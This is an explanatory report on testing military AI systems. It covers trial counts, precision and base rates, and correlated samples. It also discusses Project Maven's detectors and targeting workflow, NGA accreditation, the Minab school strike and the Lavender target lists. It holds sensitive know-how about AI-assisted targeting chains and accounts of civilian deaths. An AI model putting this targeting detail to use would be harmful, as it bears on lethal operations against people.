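# Testing military AI for intelligence analysis and cyber operations: what scalable methods would need to show

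## What a test has to establish, and how many trials that takes

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out vehicles in aerial imagery, draft written assessments, search software for flaws and defend computer networks. Before an analyst or commander relies on such a system's output, somebody has to find out how often it is wrong and in what circumstances. Militaries call this test and evaluation, and the practice is much older than AI. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study the US Air Force requested from the country's main scientific advisory body, describes how the Air Force set up a single test centre in 1951, partly to reduce its rate of aircraft accidents.

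Testing produces data on how a system behaves under stated conditions, and evaluation judges those data against stated criteria. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes both from the decision to put the system into service. The authority that makes this decision is usually outside the test organisation and weighs the testers' judgement against operational need, cost and schedule. A commander may have good reason to field a system with weaknesses, provided the testers have reported them.

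The test article is the exact version and configuration of the system under test. Retraining the model, changing the camera that feeds it or rewriting its instructions creates a new test article, and the old results may not hold for it.

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are building a system. Testers look for faults and check first the components, then the assembled product, against the technical requirements in the contract. Operational testing measures whether the kind of people who will use the system can accomplish their mission with it, in conditions as close as possible to real operations. For software that finds missile launchers in satellite images, a developmental test might count the software's mistakes on several thousand images that its developers have never seen. An operational test would give the software to working analysts on a night shift, with cloud in the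 pictures and other jobs waiting, and compare what they find with what similar analysts find without it.

An aircraft that fails its operational test goes back to developmental testing. That sequence depends on the product staying unchanged long enough to pass from one organisation to the next. AI developers continually retrain and reissue their models, and the National Academies committee could find no clear line between developmental and operational testing for AI.

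### Claims, evidence and the argument between them

Test results alone do not justify relying on a system, so engineers who certify safety-critical systems use them as evidence in an assurance case, which also contains a claim about the system and an argument that connects the evidence to the claim.

Suppose the claim is that the launcher detector will find at least nine launchers in ten over a certain region. The evidence is a test in which it found 930 out of 1,000. The argument has to explain why those 1,000 pictures can stand for next month's pictures: the same sensor, similar terrain and weather, launchers hidden the way an enemy would hide them, correct labels, the same version of the software. If the test pictures show launchers parked in the open on a desert training ground and the region is forest, the figure of 930 is perfectly accurate and has no bearing on the claim. (Specialists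 call such a difference between test data and the data met in use distribution shift.)

Richard and colleagues make this missing argument their main concern in discussing agents, which combine a model with tools and memory, for military command and control. A missing argument is harder to spot than claims without evidence or data that answers no question, because the programme has done its testing and filed its reports, which looks like assurance. They point out that every result comes from one test article, under one set of conditions, at the points the testers sampled, with the measures they chose. All four have to match operational reality before the result supports a claim about the fielded system. A fielded agent may no longer match the test article even when nobody has altered it, since what it stores can change how it behaves.

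The point predates machine learning. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warned that it is imprecise to speak of "the reliability of a software product" because a program's reliability depends on its environment. The same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another. Test data can predict reliability only if the test cases are statistically representative of the inputs the program receives in use. They added that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in a different one.

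David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it dependably does what it should, dependably avoids doing what it should not, and is dependably in the hands of people who employ it correctly. The National Academies committee recommended his framework to the Air Force. A test on stored images can address how the software performs, but testing whether people employ it correctly requires users.

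### What changes when the system is a learned model

For most equipment, testers work through a specification, which lists what the product must do. For conventional software, they also measure code coverage, the share of the program's lines or branches that the tests have run. High coverage is useful because a line that no test has run may contain an undetected fault.

Neither tool works well on a learned model. Developers show the model labelled examples, and training adjusts millions of numerical weights until its answers fit, so nobody writes down what a launcher looks like from above in every light and under every camouflage net. Speakers told the National Academies committee that it is hard to write comprehensive requirements for such a system, whose performance could shift with every update. Project Maven, the Defense Department programme that brought object recognition to drone video,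 had no formal requirements for model performance. Users accepted each model once they and the project team agreed that it did well enough against the existing, non-AI way of working. That may be a sensible way to buy a tool, but it leaves no written claim that later evidence could support or refute.

The National Academies committee's wider findings are dated, but they explain where current programmes started. As of April 2021 the Air Force had funded 80 projects that involved AI, and the committee knew of none that had come through the standard process for major purchases, with the possible exception of classified work. The service had no standard, repeatable way to test AI. The Pentagon's independent office for operational testing had not yet published formal guidance on testing AI, and one of its officials passed on to the committee the question of how much testing is enough, which the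 rest of this section addresses.

Code coverage also fails, because a typical neural network performs the same multiplications and additions whether the picture shows a launcher or a lake. A single image can therefore exercise nearly every line of its code. How the network distinguishes one image from another depends on its weights. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), an article from the US test community, lists line, branch and dataflow coverage as inadequate for machine learning. It also describes a substitute, neuron coverage, which applies the same idea to the network's internal units. Neuron coverage can reveal odd behaviour, but a high score doesn't provide an estimate of how often the model will be wrong in use.

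Aircraft testers can also fly at a few speeds and altitudes and estimate the rest, because they know from aerodynamics that behaviour between two nearby points will lie between the two results. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, an undated page from the office responsible for developmental testing at the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025), explains that this reasoning fails for learned models, because small changes in the input can produce chaotic changes in the output and no underlying theory describes performance between the test points.

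The remaining option is sampling. Testers treat the model as a closed box, give it inputs that resemble those it will receive in use, and count how many of its answers match the ground truth (the correct answers, which somebody has to establish separately).

### Recall, false alarms and precision

Imagine a detector that receives 100,000 image tiles a day, of which 10 show a launcher. It has a recall of 90%, which means that it finds nine-tenths of the real targets. Its false-alarm rate, the share of non-targets that it wrongly flags, is 0.1%. Both figures sound respectable. A day's work then looks like this:

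| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher in the tile | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No launcher | about 100 | about 99,890 | 99,990 |

The analyst receives about 109 alerts, of which 9 are real. The detector's precision, the share of flagged items that are real, is therefore a little over 8%. The detector wrongly flags only one empty tile in a thousand, but most alerts are false because there are ten thousand tiles for every launcher.

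With b for the base rate (the share of tiles that contain a target), R for recall and F for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is:

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

Recall and the false-alarm rate describe the detector on a given kind of imagery, but precision depends just as heavily on the base rate, b. On a test set of 5,000 launcher tiles and 5,000 empty ones, the same detector would produce 4,500 true alerts and 5 false ones, a precision of 99.9%. That figure is correct but useless to the analyst with 109 alerts on the screen, because launchers are much rarer in the analyst's imagery. Testers find balanced sets convenient because launchers are scarce and they want plenty of them, but they should always report the base rate alongside a precision figure from such a set. For half of the daily alerts to be real at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.1%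 to 0.009%.

Software with a precision of 8% may still be very useful, because the analyst looks at 109 tiles instead of 100,000 and misses one launcher in ten. The harm comes when someone later in the process treats an alert as a finding. A percentage the software prints beside each alert helps only if it is well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

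### How sure a sample can make anyone

The 90% in that example is the detector's true detection rate, which testers can only estimate. If the detector finds 9 of 10 launchers in a test, the estimate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to just under 100%. (If the test were repeated many times, at least 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.) The interval narrows to between 82% and 95% if the detector finds 90 of 100 launchers, and to between 88% and 92% if it finds 900 of 1,000.

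Only the launchers count towards those totals. A vendor may report a test on a million tiles, but if ten of them held launchers, the recall figure is based on ten trials. If the imagery shows ten launchers a day, collecting a thousand sightings takes a hundred days, and someone has to confirm each one.

Often the requirement takes the form of a limit: the system must fail in fewer than 1% of cases. The cheapest way to demonstrate that is a run of trials with no failures at all, and the necessary length follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability of failure in one trial, and let the trials be independent, so that the result of one gives no information about the next. The system survives one trial with probability 1 − p and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A system that fails 1% of the time would get through 100 trials unscathed in 37% of attempts, so a clean hundred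 proves little. The run has to be so long that a system that bad would seldom complete it. If "seldom" means one time in twenty, the condition is:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1%, n is 299 trials, and for p = 0.1% it is 2,995. n is roughly three divided by p, so showing that a system is ten times as reliable takes about ten times as many trials.

Probabilities apply even to software that always gives the same answer to the same input. Butler and Finelli explain why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper that starts from the same formula. A program does not wear out, and it is either right or wrong on each input, but the inputs arrive unpredictably from the outside world, so the failures do too.

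What counts as a trial depends on the failure being tested. For missed launchers, a trial is a picture containing a launcher, and ruling out a miss rate of 1% requires the system to find every launcher in 299 such pictures. For false alarms, a trial is an empty tile, which is easy to obtain. About 33,000 empty tiles without a false alert would support the 0.009% false-alarm rate that the analyst needed for even odds.

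Requiring a run with no failures can also reject a good system. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. The formula controls the chance of accepting a bad system, but not the chance of rejecting a good one. A test of 473 trials that allows at most one failure rules out a 1% failure rate with the same confidence, and a good system is more likely to pass it. Testers have to choose the plan beforehand, however. If they extend the test after each failure until they get a long enough run without one, the result no longer supports that level of confidence.

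### Why 3,000 pictures may count as 309

All of this assumed that trials are independent, which is rarely true of imagery. A drone circling a village might take thirty pictures of the same lorry in the same light. If the detector mistakes the lorry for a launcher in one picture, it will probably do so in many of the others.

Let each scene contribute m pictures, and let r be the correlation between the results for two pictures of the same scene: 0 if they have nothing to do with each other, 1 if they always agree. The average over m such pictures has a variance 1 + (m − 1)r times as large as the average over m independent ones. Dividing the total number of pictures n by that factor gives the number of independent pictures that would carry the same information:

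effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If a test uses 3,000 pictures, 30 from each of 100 scenes, and r = 0.3, the factor is 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7, so the pictures count as about 309 independent ones. A run with no failures would then barely exclude a failure rate of 1%, whereas 3,000 independent pictures would exclude 0.1%.

Extra pictures of the same scenes hardly help. With 300 from each scene instead of 30, the test set grows to 30,000 but the effective sample only to 331, and it can never pass 333, the number of scenes divided by r. Adding scenes helps more, and about 970 scenes with 30 pictures each would give an effective sample of 3,000, the size the original test set seemed to have. Similarly, in cyber tests, twenty attempts against copies of one simulated network are closer to one trial than to twenty if the question is how a system would perform on other networks.

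The correction is approximate because it concerns the variance of an average, while the zero-failure bound concerns the chance of seeing no failures at all. Choosing r is a harder problem, because a run without failures gives no information about whether failures cluster. The testers must take r from an earlier version that did fail or from a similar system, or guess it. If a report gives the number of images but not the number of scenes, its readers cannot apply the correction even with a guessed r.

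### Failures too rare to test for

When p is 1%, three divided by p is 300, which is a practical number of trials. Designers of civil aircraft aim for about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and in the early 1990s several researchers asked what it would take to demonstrate that rate for software.

Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failing during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. That implies a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. A laboratory testing one copy of the system would wait an expected 1.14 million years to observe a failure. Running ten copies side by side would cut the wait to 114,000 years, and running ten thousand would cut it to 114 years. Even then, one failure would be too few for a decent estimate of the failure probability.

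Butler and Finelli then looked for ways around the obstacle, such as extrapolating the improvement that debugging brings. In an earlier experiment, successive repairs to one program had reduced its failure probability per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. They fitted a curve to those data and extended it, generously assuming that the trend would hold. The programmers would have had to remove 23 faults, and the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

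Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in failure records from the testing of a command-and-control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose almost twelvefold while the mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They attribute this to testers catching the frequent faults early, which leaves the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Testers also can't assume that every repair works. A fix may introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't is to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure. Retraining a model carries the same risk, since it can change behaviour on inputs unrelated to the original complaint.

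Redundancy looks more promising, but it depends on the systems failing independently. If two systems each fail once in a thousand cases, and their failures are independent, both will fail together only once in a million. Butler and Finelli objected that verifying independence at such low rates requires the very testing that redundancy was supposed to avoid. Their objection also applies to neural networks. Representatives of the chip maker NVIDIA, who briefed the National Academies committee on self-driving cars, described failures in which several networks go wrong from a common cause. No known technique can analyse these failures, so testers cannot simply multiply the failure rates of two networks. NVIDIA's alternative pairs a network with conventional rule-based software and uses a third component to arbitrate between them, which at least makes the two less likely to fail on the same cases.

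Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely in service but can be tested on them quickly. With the same one-in-a-billion requirement and a tenth of a second per test, a system that handles one input a day needs only 1.3 years of testing, and one that handles an input a month needs 16 days. A tool that drafts a weekly assessment is more like these systems than like a flight computer. But Butler and Finelli added that somebody has to determine whether each answer was correct, which often takes far longer than producing it.

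Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) came to a similar view in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Cheap computing had made enormous simulated test campaigns feasible, and the doubt was now whether the software that runs the tests and the answer key that scores them can be trusted. If one label in a hundred is wrong and nobody rechecks the labels, no number of tiles will establish an error rate of one in a thousand. They also corrected the common misreading that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available, and the practical question is which claim a given budget can support, and with how much confidence.

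Most claims about analysis tools are modest enough to test. Most analysts would be happy with a detector that misses 1% of launchers, and a few hundred well-chosen scenes can confirm or refute that figure. Rare errors that are bound to occur in a large feed are much harder to test for. A mistake that occurs once in ten million tiles will turn up about every hundred days in a feed of 100,000 tiles a day. Ruling it out beforehand would take about 30 million independent trials without a failure, which is 300 days of the entire feed with the correct answer known for every tile. If that mistake could lead to a disaster, testing alone will not be enough, and the system will need another safeguard, such as limits on what it may do.

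### Risk, and why accuracy cannot express it

Whether a rare error matters depends on its consequences, because risk combines the probability of a harmful event with its severity. The simplest measure of risk multiplies the two for each possible event and adds up the products.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, does not account for the consequences of errors. The launcher detector makes about 101 errors in 100,000 tiles, which gives an accuracy of 99.9%. A program that never flagged anything would be useless, but it would score higher, at 99.99%, because its only errors would be the ten launchers it missed.

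Whether a more accurate detector is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let detector A be the one above, with 1 miss and 100 false alarms a day. Detector B finds only half of the launchers but flags only one empty tile in ten thousand, which gives it 5 misses and 10 false alarms. B is more accurate, with 15 errors to A's 101. Suppose that a false alarm interrupts an analyst for a minute and that a missed launcher does as much harm as 500 such interruptions. The daily harm is then equal to 600 interruptions for A and 2,510 for B. Suppose instead that alerts go straight to a unit that sends out a scarce aircraft to investigate, and that each wasted flight does ten times the harm of a miss. The daily harm is then equal to 1,001 misses for A and 105 for B.

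The detectors and their test results are the same in both cases. A is better whenever a miss is more than 22.5 times as harmful as a false alarm (the 90 extra false alarms divided by the 4 misses avoided), and B is better below that ratio. The people who will act on the alerts have to supply the ratio, because no test on images can measure it, and it can differ between two units that use the same software. A test report therefore needs to give misses and false alarms separately, with the base rate, so that each user can apply their own ratio.

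Multiplying each outcome's probability by its consequence and adding the results can produce an acceptable average that hides a very unlikely but disastrous event, and testing cannot pin down a probability that small. The National Academies committee wanted far stricter scrutiny for systems on which a mission or someone's safety depends than for the rest. It also counted delay as a risk, since forces that wait for a perfect test keep using whatever they had before, which has its own error rate. The official from the operational test office told the committee that one of his office's main aims was to prevent "intolerable outcomes", but he acknowledged that someone would still have to determine what those were for each system.

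## Project Maven and the recognition of objects in imagery

The US Department of Defense set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were filming more than its analysts could watch. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded around the clock and some of the footage went unreviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The project's first models picked out objects in drone video. By December 2017 people had labelled 150,000 images by hand to train them, and that month the models went to analysts supporting drone missions against Islamic State. The training set later grew to at least four million images of military objects.

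Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-integration company Palantir became the main contractor. Its platform, Maven Smart System, maps the detectors' output alongside radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources in its copy in 2024. The platform had more than 20,000 users by May 2025. Since 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, has produced the computer-vision models. "Maven" can mean either the detectors or the platform, so a claim about the accuracy of one may not apply to the other.

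### From a box on the screen to a target

A detector marks a region of an image, labels the type of object in it and assigns a confidence score. The user of Maven Smart System sees a yellow box and can confirm or reject the label. To nominate the object as a target (formally propose it for attack), staff also need its coordinates, information about the location from other sources, and a judgement that attacking it would be lawful and worthwhile. CSIS describes public Pentagon demonstrations in which the user then compares the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack from the same screen.

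The detector performs only the first step in this chain. A correct box around a lorry does not show whose lorry it is or who lives next door. Some targets never pass through a detector, because planners choose buildings that analysts entered in a database years earlier. The later steps have also become faster. One senior targeting officer estimated that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes.

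### Scoring a detector

Testers compare the detector's boxes with boxes that people have drawn on the same pictures. The boxes rarely match exactly, so testers need a rule for when they are close enough. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area both boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical ones, and a common rule accepts a detection at 0.5 or more.

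A lorry measuring 6 metres by 3 fills a box of 20 by 10 pixels in a satellite picture with 30-centimetre pixels. If the detector draws a box of the right size but two pixels too far right and two too low, the boxes share 144 pixels and together cover 256. The score is 0.56, and the lorry counts as found. With a shift of three pixels each way, the boxes share 119 pixels out of 281, and the score is 0.42. The test then records two errors, a missed lorry and a false alarm, although an analyst would see that the box marks the lorry. The same three-pixel shift on a building of 200 by 100 pixels scores 0.91. Two careful people can easily differ by a pixel when they draw a box round a small, blurred vehicle, so some of the measured error comes from the labels.

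Users can set the minimum confidence score a box needs to appear on the screen. A lower threshold finds more targets but raises more false alarms. Average precision sums up the detector's performance over all thresholds. To calculate it, testers rank the boxes from highest to lowest confidence and work down the list. At each correct box, they record the precision so far, which is the share of boxes up to that point that are correct. They then add up these figures and divide by the number of labelled objects, so an object the detector missed contributes zero.

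Suppose the labels mark four lorries, and the detector returns five boxes that are, in order of confidence, right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision at the three correct boxes is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, so:

average precision = (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69

Now suppose the third box did contain a lorry, half hidden by a tree, that the labellers missed. With the labels corrected, there are five lorries and the first four boxes are all correct, so the average precision is 4/5, or 0.80, even though the detector's output has not changed.

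Labels can also make a detector look better than it is. If a net hides a launcher so well that neither the labeller nor the detector notices it, the test records no error. Recall measured this way covers only the objects people could see in the image. To measure how many hidden objects the detector finds, testers need to know independently what is there, for instance by parking vehicles at surveyed positions and photographing them from above. They also have to decide what counts as a correct detection. In the first of the US Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises, in 2020, software found a tank in satellite images, a person approved the target and a rocket launcher hit it. Some accounts describe the tank as decommissioned and others as inflatable. If it was inflatable, the exercise counted as a success a strike that in a war would waste a rocket on a decoy.

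Good labels are expensive. Federal News Network (2024) reported that NGA was seeking bids for a labelling contract with an expected ceiling of more than $700 million, which NGA's director called the largest labelling effort in the US government.

An analyst using the detector works at one threshold and needs to know the recall and false-alarm rate there, but average precision also includes results at thresholds nobody would choose. Testers also commonly average it across object types, so an excellent score on ships can offset a poor one on launchers.

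### The 84% and 60% figures

In early 2024 Bloomberg published the only widely quoted accuracy figures for Maven in the field. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army formation that has done most of the testing, could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, compared with closer to 60% for Maven. Maven's accuracy could drop to 30% on a snowy day. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) describes the 60% figure as Defense Department data.

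The press accounts that repeat these numbers do not include a test report, which makes the numbers hard to interpret. "Correctly identify a tank" could mean finding the tanks in a large picture, which is recall, or telling a tank from a lorry once someone has pointed to it, which is easier. The accounts give no false-alarm rate, so a reader cannot tell whether the soldiers found more tanks simply by flagging more objects. The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of tanks. If each side had seen 20, the scores would have been about 17 and 12, and two equally good observers would differ by at least that much roughly 15% of the time. With several hundred independent scenes, chance would be very unlikely to produce a gap this large.

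The snow figure is more informative than the average because it identifies a condition in which users should expect poor performance. All three figures are now out of date. The soldiers and companies who used Maven in Europe made 62 rounds of changes to it in ten months, and many newer models have followed those of 2024.

Officials have since published measures of speed and volume. NGA's then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that computer vision had helped analysts sort through 40% more sensor imagery in a year, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*. Breaking Defense (2025) quoted him as saying that one targeting cell in an exercise cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes. CSIS adds that a cell of about 20 people using the platform matched one that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003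 Iraq war. It also asserts that the platform speeds up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour, but does not give the error rate needed to support that claim. Neither NGA nor the Pentagon's test offices appears to have published a later accuracy figure for Maven's detectors.

### Snow, sensors and camouflage

The drop in performance in snow is an example of distribution shift. Snow blurs a tank's outline and covers the ground that made it stand out, and a model trained on few snowy pictures is unlikely to have learned which features remain visible. A move from desert to forest brings shadows and partly hidden vehicles. A new camera changes the size and sharpness of every object, and a radar satellite produces images without colour in which metal corners appear bright. Camouflage is harder to plan for, because the enemy chooses it and can change it after learning what the detector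 finds.

A single average can conceal all of this. Here is an invented test of a tank detector that has to reach 85% recall:

| Condition | Scenes with a tank | Tanks found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground, summer | 700 | 665 | 95% |
| Woodland, summer | 200 | 170 | 85% |
| Snow | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| All scenes | 1,000 | 865 | 86.5% |

The detector passes. Its overall recall is a weighted average, in which each condition counts according to its share of the scenes. If the army then fights a winter campaign in which 80% of the scenes have snow and the other two conditions make up 10% each, the weights change and recall becomes:

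0.1 × 95% + 0.1 × 85% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%

The detector is the same in the campaign as it was in the test. A stratified test sets a quota of scenes for each condition in advance and reports each result separately, so that users can weight the results by how common each condition is in their own theatre. Each quota has to be large enough to support its own conclusion. Even with 100 snowy scenes, the 95% confidence interval for recall in snow runs from about 21% to 40%.

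Four kinds of terrain, three seasons, three sensors and camouflage on or off make 72 combinations of test conditions. Ruling out a miss rate of 10% in one combination takes 29 independent scenes without a miss, or 2,088 scenes for all 72. For a miss rate of 1%, the total is 21,528. Testers can use fewer scenes if they assume that the effects of snow and of a new sensor add up, but a learned model may do much worse than the sum when both occur together.

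An easier option is for developers to claim less by declaring an envelope, the set of conditions within which their test results hold. For example, an envelope might require optical pictures with pixels of 50 centimetres or smaller, the sun at least 20 degrees above the horizon and no snow on the ground. Software can read the sensor, date and sun angle from the data that usually come with a picture, and look up snow cover in weather data. It can then withhold or mark the detector's output when the conditions fall outside the envelope. The 30% result becomes a published limit, and the commander of a winter campaign knows to ask for another detector or more analysts.

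Software can look for changes that no one listed by comparing each new picture with the training pictures. One common method takes the numbers that the network's inner layers produce for an image and measures how far they are from those for the training set. If the distance exceeds a chosen limit, the software warns the user that the picture is unfamiliar. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a feed of 100,000 ordinary tiles would produce 5,000 false warnings. The method is also weakest against good camouflage, because a launcher that looks like woodland produces a familiar picture of woodland.

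### What NGA accredits

In August 2024, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) announced a pilot program to accredit models that work on imagery, called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (GEOINT is short for geospatial intelligence). DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the pilot was meant to set a new government standard for assessing whether vision models are robust and reliable. In a press release, NGA (2024) defined accreditation as an evaluation of "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures".

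On that definition, NGA examines how a programme builds and tests its models. An examiner would presumably check who labelled the pictures, whether any test pictures had leaked into the training set and which conditions the tests covered. By accrediting a model, NGA vouches that the developer's figures come from a sound process. Accreditation does not establish the model's recall in a particular setting, such as forests in January, and a programme with excellent procedures could honestly report a recall of 30% in snow. NGA appears to have published neither a pass mark nor a list of conditions that every test must include, so outsiders cannot tell how well an accredited model had to perform, or in which conditions.

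Buyers may read more into accreditation by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) than it shows. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the agency was inviting companies to put their vision models through a 90-day accreditation process. It says that accredited models count as vetted for operational use and may give their makers an advantage in bidding for contracts. Accreditation is a useful first filter for a purchaser without a test team, but it is not evidence about a particular theatre, for which the purchaser still needs results by condition. Independence is also a concern, because the trade publication MeriTalk notes that NGA oversees the development of Maven's own vision models, so the developer and the accreditor of those models belong to the same agency.

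### The Iran campaign and the Minab school

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran. American forces used Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before the platform existed. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) gives a total of 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

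Accounts differ on what the software contributed. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, within the platform to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Livingstone writes that the system generated hundreds of coordinates, while the forces hit more than 1,000 targets. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) cites senior officials who said that the platform identified top-priority targets and helped to choose the weapons. These accounts describe different tasks, and none of the totals shows how many targets were correctly identified. It is also not publicly known how many of the targets were first flagged by an object detector.

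On the first day, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. Iranian state media gave a higher figure. By June the United States had acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base there.

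The Pentagon investigated but has apparently not published its findings. In October Bloomberg reported that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff not to expect a release before the 3 November elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Most of what is known therefore comes from anonymous officials. Many articles also repeat a single Bloomberg investigation, so their agreement does little to confirm it.

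The clearest failure in these accounts is in the data. The main US targeting database listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, relaying Bloomberg, says that commercial satellite images showed walls between the school and the military compound by about 2017, and a football field and brightly painted structures a year later. An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the targeting database. Planners reportedly relied on satellite imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school.

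Officials also describe failures by people and in procedures. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or contradictory intelligence, but it did not do so before the strike. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, also drawing on Bloomberg, adds that the platform had helped cut work on target lists from hours to minutes and that no member of the military's civilian-harm teams had reviewed the site. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a somewhat different account from CNN's sources, who said in July that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, but that officials repeatedly ignored them for the sake of speed. The two accounts may concern different software or different staff. The difference matters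 for testing because engineers can look for a missing warning in the software, but they can find out whether users ignore warnings only by testing the system with users under time pressure.

None of these accounts attributes the strike to an error by a vision model. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* says there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned. Palantir, which has an obvious interest, says the same and adds that it is not responsible for the underlying data. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Former officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that AI-supported systems in the war had largely performed as programmed. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a learned model can perform as programmed at any error rate. Without the investigation's report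 or any accuracy figures from the campaign, outsiders cannot rule out detector errors at other sites.

Testing detectors would not have prevented what officials describe at Minab, where the mistake was in an outdated record. A model that marked the school as a building would have been right. Records need a separate test. Testers could collect sites whose use changed at a known time, give the system the old entry with newer pictures and notes, and count how often it raises a warning. They would also need to include unchanged sites to measure false alarms. Even if 99% of a database's entries are correct, a list of 1,000 sites drawn from it would contain about ten errors.

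Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the platform, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which also relays Bloomberg's reporting. The platform can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the new tools had already found some anomalies, but did not say how many the tools had missed. The platform still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so a person has to act on each warning and update the record.

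## Lavender and the human check on machine-made target lists

Unlike public accounts of Maven, the reporting on Lavender, software that Israeli intelligence used in Gaza, describes a trial that persuaded the army to rely on it. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, drew on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, the software scored people for likely membership of armed groups, staff checked a sample of its output by hand and found 90% of it correct, and the army then let officers adopt its lists after a check that took seconds. The Israeli military rejects this description of both the software and the procedure.

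### What the officers described

According to the article, reprinted by the AI Incident Database, developers trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software looked for the same characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, does not name Lavender but lists characteristics that such a machine could use, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

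About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff took a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and checked them by hand. They judged that the software was right about the person's affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then approved the lists for general use and did not require anyone to look at the raw intelligence behind an entry. At its peak, Lavender flagged 37,000 people.

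A senior officer, whom the article calls B., said that he spent about 20 seconds on each entry and handled dozens a day. He checked that the target was a man, usually by listening to the target's voice, because the armed wings have no women and any woman flagged was probably a mistake. Officers had checked more thoroughly at first, he said, but stopped doing so once the software proved right most of the time.

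### The military's account, and what nobody outside can verify

In a statement to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using any AI system that identifies operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said it was not a list of people eligible for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law, and require a separate assessment of the military advantage and expected harm to civilians for each target. JNS's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians* reports that the military repeated the main points on 1 October 2026 and added that operational commanders make the final decision on every strike.

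The two accounts of the human check conflict less than they seem to, because the military describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did, which may not have followed those directives. The accounts do conflict directly about the software. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described a system that rated people by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, while stressing that people make the decisions. His description is closer to the officers' account than to the military's term "database", but he was speaking of a system first used in 2021, which may have differed from the one used in this war.

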